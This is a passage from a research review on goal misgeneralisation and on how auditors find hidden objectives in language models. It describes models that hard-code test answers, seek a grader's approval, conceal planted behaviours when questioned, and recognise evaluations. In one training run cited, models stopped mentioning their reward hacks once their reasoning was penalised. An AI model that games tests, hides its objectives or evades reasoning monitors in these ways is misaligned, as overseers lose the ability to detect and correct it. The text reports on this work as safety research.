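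The third game had keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and is the only way to earn a reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting them was most of the task. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

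In this game, the agent was never rewarded during training for collecting keys for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to collect them partly because it had chances to do so more often than it received rewards from chests, which made this proxy goal easier to learn.

### Following the wrong guide

The researchers designed these games to produce goal misgeneralisation, but Shah and colleagues describe a case that arose by accident. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changed from one game to the next. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

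Shah and colleagues then introduced an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following the anti-expert even though its inputs included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to detect the problem.

They compared this with a failure of competence, in which they flipped the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. The stuck agent lost little reward, far less than an agent loses by skilfully following the anti-expert. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation is stricter than that of Langosco and colleagues because it also requires the agent to be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They count an agent as capable if a small amount of extra training or prompting would make it do the task well.

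### Many rewards for one policy

In the corridor example there were only two goals to choose between. With an open list, far more reward functions fit the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice and learns her preferences from two earlier choices:

| Choice | Flight Alice took | Flights she turned down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-stop, night, price 7 | One stop, night, price 4; one stop, day, price 8 |
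| 2 | Non-stop, night, price 8 | One stop, night, price 5; one stop, day, price 7 |

Alice's true preferences give a flight −1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. Her choices also fit +1 for price, −5 for stops and +2 for night, because she always took the only non-stop flight. Suppose she now chooses between two non-stop flights, a daytime one for 4 and a night one for 8. They score −4 and −11 under her true preferences but 4 and 10 under the alternative, so an assistant using the alternative would book the expensive night flight.

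Another choice by Alice could settle this case, but some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward function that leave behaviour the same. Multiplying every reward by 2 is one. Another is potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

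Here the agent takes action a to move from situation s to situation s′. The function Φ can assign any number to a situation, but it must assign 0 to situations where a run ends. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount factor γ, a number below 1.

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 in a doorway and 0 everywhere else. The new function adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 when the agent enters the doorway and subtracts 5 when it leaves. If the agent leaves on the next step, the penalty is discounted to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 at the time of entering, so it cancels the bonus. The best policy is the same as before, so observing an agent that follows it can't show whether the agent's goal includes the doorway bonus and penalty.

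Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless if all the remaining reward functions lead to the same outcome in the intended use. In a new environment, however, they can lead to different outcomes. Rewards for impossible moves have no effect on behaviour, so they cannot be inferred from it. The agent cannot walk through the end wall in ordinary CoinRun levels, so no number of those levels could have shown how it would treat that move, which became possible when the wall was made permeable.

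Estimating how strongly an agent prefers one option to another requires an assumption about how reliably it chooses the better one. Many methods assume that agents are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often but not always. The odds of choosing A over B are then e^(β × difference in value), where β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time, the difference in value is about 1 if β is 1, and about 0.5 if β is 2. The same choices can therefore come from a strong preference followed unreliably or a weaker one followed more reliably.

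### Assumptions about rationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer who assumes nothing about an agent's rationality cannot rule out any reward function, even with perfect knowledge of the agent's policy. The paper describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) is the observed policy. Its first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy.

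The following pairs explain any policy, including that of the agent that runs past coins:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent actually does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and follows the observed policy | 0 for everything |

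Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out these odd pairs of planner and reward, because they are among the simplest. Describing each pair takes little more than describing the policy, while a realistic account of a person must also separate their wishes from their biases. Reversing both the planner and the reward in a realistic account gives an explanation that is about as simple but attributes the opposite wishes to the person. Part of the argument is informal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

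They conclude that observers need assumptions that they cannot derive from the agent's behaviour. The corridor example assumed that an agent steps towards its goal 90% of the time. If the analyst assumes 10% instead, the same four steps to the right give a 99.98% probability that the agent's goal was the coin at the left end.

The agent is still predictable, because all the pairs in the table yield the same policy and therefore the same actions in every situation. The choice between them matters if someone gives the inferred reward function to a more capable system, which may then do things the original agent never would. The theorem concerns only behaviour, so evidence about how a network computes its actions can still favour one explanation over another.

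### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for such evidence in one of Langosco and colleagues' agents (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). The agent had 3.5 million parameters and had trained on mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They first studied its behaviour in 5,239 mazes with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate.

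The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so neither "go to the cheese" nor "go to the corner" fully describes its behavior. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. Cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the agent more, even after controlling for the number of steps to it. The researchers describe the agent as pursuing different goals in different contexts, but a single policy that weighs closeness against direction would fit these results equally well.

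About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. Mini and colleagues inspected the channels by eye and picked out 11 whose high values followed the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze and recorded how often the most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. If the channels carried only the position of the cheese, the 11% should have been zero, so they also carry something else that affects the agent's choices.

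When Mini and colleagues set just one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. This worked less well for targets far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better still. Other parts of the network must therefore respond to the cheese too, but the researchers did not find them.

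They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector while the agent was running made it much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector controlled how strongly the agent pursued cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to go for the cheese. The researchers report that subtracting the vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network.

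The experiments thus identify part of the network's representation of the cheese's location and show that the agent uses it to choose actions. They provide less evidence about why cheese attracts the agent or how the network weighs it against the corner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, they identify an input to the decision but do not separate a planner from a reward.

### Training against the worst levels

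Friedl and colleagues' second impossibility result has a counterpart for goals. If two goals have the same best policies in every training situation, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training data with some distinguishing levels, but very few. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner earns 0.99 on average, while a perfect agent earns 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal. Their first theorem generalises this example.

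Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), with the maximum over all policies π′

V(π, θ) is the average total reward of policy π on level θ. Ordinary training maximises the average of V over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the mix that gives the agent the most regret, and the agent learns to keep that worst case small. If the agent ignores cheese, the adversary chooses levels with the cheese away from the corner, where the agent's regret is 1 rather than 0.01. By the second theorem, an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum scores within ε of the best possible average on any mix of levels from the same space, so nobody has to guess the proxy in advance.

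An adversary that only looked for low scores would not work as well, because it could keep choosing levels that no agent can solve, which have zero regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun, the smallest share Langosco and colleagues tried, is evidently not a general threshold. In the game with cheese in the corner, every version of regret-based training succeeded at 1%. The most advanced version, which edited existing levels and used the exact best score for each one, succeeded in all three games at every share above zero.

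In practice, a developer rarely knows the best possible score and has to estimate it, for example from the highest score so far. In the game with keys and chests, this estimate guided the adversary so poorly that the editing version did worse than ordinary training. The approach also requires a simulator that can produce levels that distinguish between the possible goals, and a reward function that is correct in those levels. It would not help with the second maze of Langosco and colleagues if the designers had never decided whether the agent should seek yellow gems or red lines.

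### Predicting preferences from training history

The experiments so far tested one proxy at a time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured preferences between many objects. They trained 298 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a blue diamond in small mazes. Some agents trained on one target object and others on two in succession, and some mazes also contained a second object that earned no reward. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. Four colours and six shapes give 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and each agent played 100 games with each pair.

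They summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. Every object gets one score, and the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

If A leads by 200 points, for example, the agent chooses A 76% of the time. The scores only work if the agent's choices are consistent. No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

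Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. Excluding near-ties, in which the two choice rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although most of the test pairs were unlike anything in their training.

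Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The strength of the effect also varied a lot between features. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. Testing one pair of objects is therefore not enough to show whether a type of network favours colour or shape.

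Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. An agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two targets shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature.

To forecast such preferences, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training changes them. The simulation never looks at the agent's network. When there is only one object in the training maze, the result is a simple rule for the value V of any object x after training on a target g:

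new V(x) = old V(x) + [K(x, g) / K(g, g)] × [1/τ − old V(g)]

K measures the similarity of two objects, and 1/τ is the value that the target reaches by the end of training. The researchers estimated K, τ and the starting values from the agents' choices, using 57 numbers for all 298 agents. With their estimates, 1/τ is 1.43, and training on a red cross has the following effects:

| Object | Similarity to red cross | Value before | Value after |
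|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 12.57 | −1.38 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 7.87 | −1.19 | 0.57 |
| Red diamond | 3.66 | −1.76 | −0.94 |

The odds of choosing one object over another are e raised to the difference in their values. The blue cross's value is 1.51 higher than the red diamond's, so the model predicts that the agent will choose the blue cross in about 82% of the games in which it reaches either object.

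The rule also explains why an agent has less to learn when the objects in the two stages share a feature. If the agent has already trained on red diamonds, a red cross starts the second stage with a higher value, so the gap to 1.43 is smaller and training changes the agent less.

The full model correctly predicted the more popular object in 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when the researchers left out games in which the agent reached neither object. A version that considered only the last stage of training scored 77.28% and 71.69% on the same two measures. A version that knew both stages but not their order scored 87.10% and 78.58%, nearly matching the full model. These forecasts therefore depended far more on what an agent had trained on than on the order of the stages, even though the order had a clear effect in some cases.

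The researchers calculated these percentages on the same agents they used to estimate the 57 numbers. When they held back a quarter of the training histories, the average error hardly increased. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than chance.

### Beyond small mazes

Shah and colleagues note that many of their examples were designed to show goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The same is true of the examples with the coin, the cheese and the keys. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed for each agent. They also warn that their model may fail when the value of a goal is not the sum of the values of its features.

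In a maze, the candidate goals are places and objects, which an experimenter can list and move. In one of Shah and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a scheduling assistant has learned to book restaurants because Alice always met her friends there before the pandemic. To catch this in advance, a tester would have to think of a pandemic, or of whatever other condition had never varied during training. For a language model, there are far more such conditions and possible objectives to consider.

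The maze agents also could not tell that they were being tested, so their choices are good evidence of what they would do in similar mazes. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that pursues an unintended goal but understands that its developers will shut it down if it behaves badly, so during training it would behave exactly like a system with the intended goal. Moving the coin would not expose such a system if it recognised the new level as a test.

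## Finding the objective a language model acquired in training

The language-model equivalent of moving the coin in CoinRun is giving the model a request that it would answer differently depending on which of the candidate objectives it has learned. Ordinary training contains few such requests. Suppose a developer rewards a model for solving programming tasks. An automatic test checks each program, and a second model, the grader, scores the accompanying explanation. On a normal task, a correct program with a clear explanation earns the most reward, and the model would try to write one whether its behavioural objective was to be helpful, to please the grader or to score well on the test.

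The objectives come apart when the test or the grader is wrong about what the user needs:

| Request | Be helpful | Please the grader | Score well on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, sound test | correct program | correct program | correct program |
| The test expects a wrong answer | correct program and a warning about the test | depends on what the grader notices | program that returns the wrong answer |
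| The user wants no explanation, but the grader likes long ones | no explanation | long explanation | no preference |

A single answer is not enough to identify a model's objective. A model that returns a wrong answer to satisfy a faulty test may be seeking the grader's approval, or it may have assumed that the user wanted the test to pass even if the answer was wrong. A better experiment changes what the model believes about the grader while keeping the user's needs the same. For example, one prompt could mention that the grader prefers long explanations and another that it prefers short ones. A model that seeks the grader's approval should follow the stated preference in both cases, while a helpful model should do what the user asked each time. The experiment fails if the model doesn't believe the prompt, or if it recognises a test and infers that its real grader favours the helpful answer.

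These experiments also depend on having a short list of possible objectives. An auditor who receives a new model has no such list and must think of the right hypothesis before testing it.

### The 2025 auditing game

In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a hidden objective, and other teams try to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

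The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* describes the objective as reward-model sycophancy. A model with this objective gives whatever response it expects a reward model to score highly, which is close to a pure case of "please the grader". Marks and colleagues implanted the objective using documents that described the behaviour, then trained the model to conceal it when asked.

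Two of the techniques from that study get around such training by changing the format of the conversation. In user persona sampling, the auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. In text completion, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue raw text. The model learned to conceal its objective while writing as the assistant, and that behavior may not carry over to other roles.

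One model and four teams are too few to show how reliable any technique is. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another auditing game in which teams that could only chat with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. Human teams also cannot repeat a game, because they would already know the answer.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead of human teams, and 56 models instead of one. They made each model by training Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, to show one of 14 behaviours. Some versions always flatter the user, some invent citations about AI safety, and some slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. One behaviour matches the last column of the table above. Given an impossible programming problem, the model writes the expected test answers into its program and presents it as a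 complete solution. As with the quirky models, the researchers chose the fault, so they can check an auditor's answer.

The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the behaviour had supposedly appeared. Many of these models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The weaker method trained them to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised answers that did.

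The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned a target at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. Each target went through 16 runs with every set of tools:

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
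| User persona sampling, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best configurations, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, ran the target on all of them and passed the results to the agent. Without this help, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it.

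The averages combine targets with very different success rates. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training. On models trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion with generated prompts worked in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, which is less surprising given that those models had practised writing documents.

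Tools that read or edit activations followed a similar pattern. Among models with weaker concealment training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models and made almost no difference on demonstration-trained ones. Among models with stronger concealment training, they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points.

### From a clue to a hypothesis

Some clues led the agent directly to the hidden behaviour. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which showed only when a user asked about specific legislation. With ordinary chat, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs on one of the document-trained models. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of features that people can often interpret, showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs.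 With two of the generated-prompt tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, without reading activations.

The agent also failed to use other clues. In a model that wrote test answers into its programs, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding instead of giving the model a problem it could not solve. Petri's summaries explicitly described another model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent attributed it to sycophancy. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces accurate evidence without making the investigator more likely to reach the right conclusion.

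The gap may shrink with stronger investigators, since much better models than Haiku 4.5 now exist. Every target in the benchmark has a planted behaviour and the agent knows this, so the success rates don't measure how often it would falsely report one in a normal model. Honesty steering suggests that false alarms could be common, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have.

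### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The success of activation-reading tools on document-trained models has a possible explanation that is bad news for real audits. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a single subject changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. Their method needs both the original model and the fine-tuned one:

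1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the activations for the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) at a middle layer.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the difference over all the samples for each of the five positions.
3. Insert the average difference into a prompt that makes the model name related words, or add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated requests.

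In symbols, the difference at position j is

δⱼ = average of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before fine-tuning)

where hⱼ is the list of activations. If the fine-tuning had affected only relevant inputs, δⱼ should have been close to zero or meaningless on random web text.

One model acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The words obtained from its δ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply began with a "cozy cat coffee". They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and gave the results to an AI agent that could also question both versions of each model. This agent did more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the broad purpose of the training, and over 30 times better at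 identifying specific details.

The traces are most informative about the subject of the training. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the agent reported training in technical culinary instruction, and the grader gave it 3 out of 5. The agent identified the general subject but not the false facts, which an auditor would mostly want to know about.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the examples in a narrow data set share some concept, so the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that concept everywhere. When they removed the shift, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the shift, although the model then sometimes learned the intended material less well.

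They warn that models with implanted objectives may therefore be poor stand-ins for models that acquired an objective during broad training. An objective such as "please the grader" would come from rewards on thousands of different tasks, which would share no subject that δ could reveal. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own 56 models. The same tools would probably have more trouble finding an objective that nobody implanted than results from the auditing game and the benchmark suggest.

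### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also teach a model more than its examples contain. Some of the models Minder and colleagues examined were trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports, and became broadly misaligned, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The financial examples fit "give reckless advice about money" and "give harmful advice" equally well, and the models trained on them learned something closer to the second.

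Telling these two functions apart requires questions about topics other than finance, since a test on held-out financial questions cannot separate them. Researchers discovered the effect by asking questions outside the training topic. Jan Betley and colleagues, who named it, fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and found that the models gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming.

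Their control experiment helps identify what the models had learned. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. If learning to write insecure code were enough to cause broad misalignment, both groups should have shown it. The two datasets differed in what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it, which no label mentioned.

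Evidence from inside the networks supports the same conclusion. Minder and colleagues report that other researchers have shown that features representing personas can control emergent misalignment. Their own agent combined both kinds of evidence when it examined a model trained on risky financial advice. The activation differences yielded words such as "stocks" and "investments", and the agent concluded that the model favoured extreme risks even outside finance, for which it received full marks.

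### Turning activations into text

An auditor who suspects nothing in particular would like a tool that describes whatever is in the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one out of two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations h and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average of

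‖h − r(z)‖²

where r(z) is the reconstruction. A description that leaves out something important about h makes it harder to reconstruct, so the verbaliser has a reason to include it. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the verbaliser's text to make sense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbaliser to summarise the text that produced the activations, which gives it a readable style. They then penalise it for moving too far from that starting point.

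Researchers used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another foreign language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, well before it produced a Russian word. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The model had learned its training target correctly, but the labels were wrong, and the researchers needed a hypothesis about what the model had inferred to find the error.

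A second result suggests that models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the descriptions mentioned being evaluated more than 5% of the time on 10 of 16 safety evaluations. On seven of these, the model never wrote that it was being evaluated. The rate in ordinary use was about 4%, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence of this by itself. The better evidence is that the rate fell when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the tests to look more realistic.

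They also had AI agents use the tool to audit the model from the 2025 game. These agents found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools. The agents could also succeed without access to the model's training data, which agents in earlier work had needed.

### False details and restated text

The descriptions contain false statements. For example, if a text mentions a historical dynasty, the description may name a king of that dynasty who never appears in the text. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces this to the training objective, which tests whether a description contains enough to recover the activations. The objective does not penalize a false claim that leaves the reconstructor's output unchanged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise paying attention to claims that recur over several neighbouring words, and to themes more than specifics.

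Another objection is that the verbaliser may only restate the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 12 fine-tuned models that give hints about a secret word but never say it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, although the verbaliser had not been trained on the fine-tuned models. Copying cannot explain this result, but a good guesser might still get some of the words from the hints.

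In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to identify facts such as the native language of an essay's author or the period in which a book was written. The model was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so the activations held information that it did not use when answering from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B when each read only the text, so a more capable model can infer from the text some of what the descriptions reveal about a small model's activations.

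In their harder test, the researchers tried to identify the cause of a mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct option, followed by one with the square beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether the answer changed. They then asked another model to judge from the description alone whether the square had caused the mistake.

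Bazzani and Mossing let the verbaliser see more layers and earlier positions, and near the end of training they rewarded it for true claims. Most of their other scores rose and the descriptions became more accurate, but the judgements about the square did not improve, nor did training beyond the first 100 of 500 steps help them. One explanation they consider is that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

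### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues tested the same ability on a much wider range of behaviours. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt, looks for anything unexpected, and has an agent run between 5 and 15 experiments to explain it. Each experiment edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one example, a model kept making a coding mistake because a function's parameter names were misleading, which implies that renaming them should make the mistake less common.

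A second agent, usually Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict the measured outcomes. Given the original transcript and one proposed edit, it estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. Some versions of the agent could also inspect the target model's activations up to five times with a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). Agents with these tools predicted no better than agents with the transcript alone, even after manual and automated attempts to help them use the tools better. This was true for both target models and all three families of predictor.

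Sometimes a tool did help. In the coding example, the autoencoder described the model as probably generating a random integer between "min" and "max", which pointed to the misleading names. But other descriptions left out what mattered or misled the agent, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The descriptions nearly always included both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that the edit would change, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never included the causal link between them.

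Karvonen and colleagues had picked these three tools because each had helped in auditing games with fine-tuned models. The contrast fits the warning from Minder and colleagues. A planted behaviour leaves a strong trace that a tool can identify, and an agent can then confirm the rest by asking questions. An agent investigating an everyday mistake has no such trace to work from and needs to know the mistake's cause, which is harder to read from activations than its subject.

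The negative result is limited because most of the behaviours were simple. A more elaborate one, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation. In practice, auditors also tend to ask what a model knew or believed. Bazzani and Mossing mention cases from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader. Auditors could not have drawn that hypothesis from a transcript, because neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned a grader.

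An auditor usually then needs to know whether the thought affected what the model did. If a model represents a grader but would have written the same program without thinking of it, its objective may well be to help. Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims that rest on such tools as suggestive only, and checking them by changing the prompt or the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a small check of this kind while Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet. The description of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own. The model used the new ending about half the time, so the plan did influence the poem, though some of the endings were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house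 of a cat".

### Asking the model

The easiest way to learn a model's objective is to ask for it. Before concealment training, many of Sheshadri and colleagues' models described their hidden behaviour when asked, including models that had seen only demonstrations of it and no description. So a model can sometimes report what fine-tuning has taught it. A little concealment training then removed most of these disclosures, but the behaviour remained. A denial is therefore weak evidence, because training can change a model's answer to "what is your objective?" without changing the rest of its behaviour.

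Training can also improve a model's ability to describe its own behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a method from April 2026, introspection adapters, which trains models to report the behaviours they picked up in fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on measured outcomes to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both models improved on new kinds of question, including whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although their training had contained no such hints. They may have learned to use information about themselves, or just what usually influences language models. One could test this by training a different model on the same data and checking whether it predicts the first model's behaviour just as well.

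### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text has often been the easiest place to find an unwanted objective. A plan to write the test answers into a program, for example, may appear explicitly in the reasoning. Developers are then tempted to penalise the model for writing the plan down.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through unintended shortcuts) also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the same period, so someone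 who monitored only the words would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

Those figures imply a larger change than the share alone shows. If we use the signs in the solutions to measure the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones rose about fourfold, from about 11 to about 46, while the openly mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to about 80.

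A model might stop mentioning its shortcuts for other reasons, for instance because they become routine. Google therefore looked at a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. The mentions stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty is the likely cause, although the evidence comes from only two runs.

Rewarding candour can have the opposite effect. The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* (2025) reports on a method that trains models to acknowledge reward hacking in their reasoning, which reduced undetected cases from 88% to 6%. Together, the two experiments show that models can describe the same behaviour very differently depending on how they were trained. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning is good evidence that the model took it, but the absence of any mention is much weaker evidence that the model took none. Before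 giving that absence any weight, an auditor needs to know whether the developer ever trained on the model's reasoning.

Written reasoning may also become less informative even without pressure on it, as models learn to do more of their reasoning internally. Lindsey (2026) notes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitors that read activations. The team finds that translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
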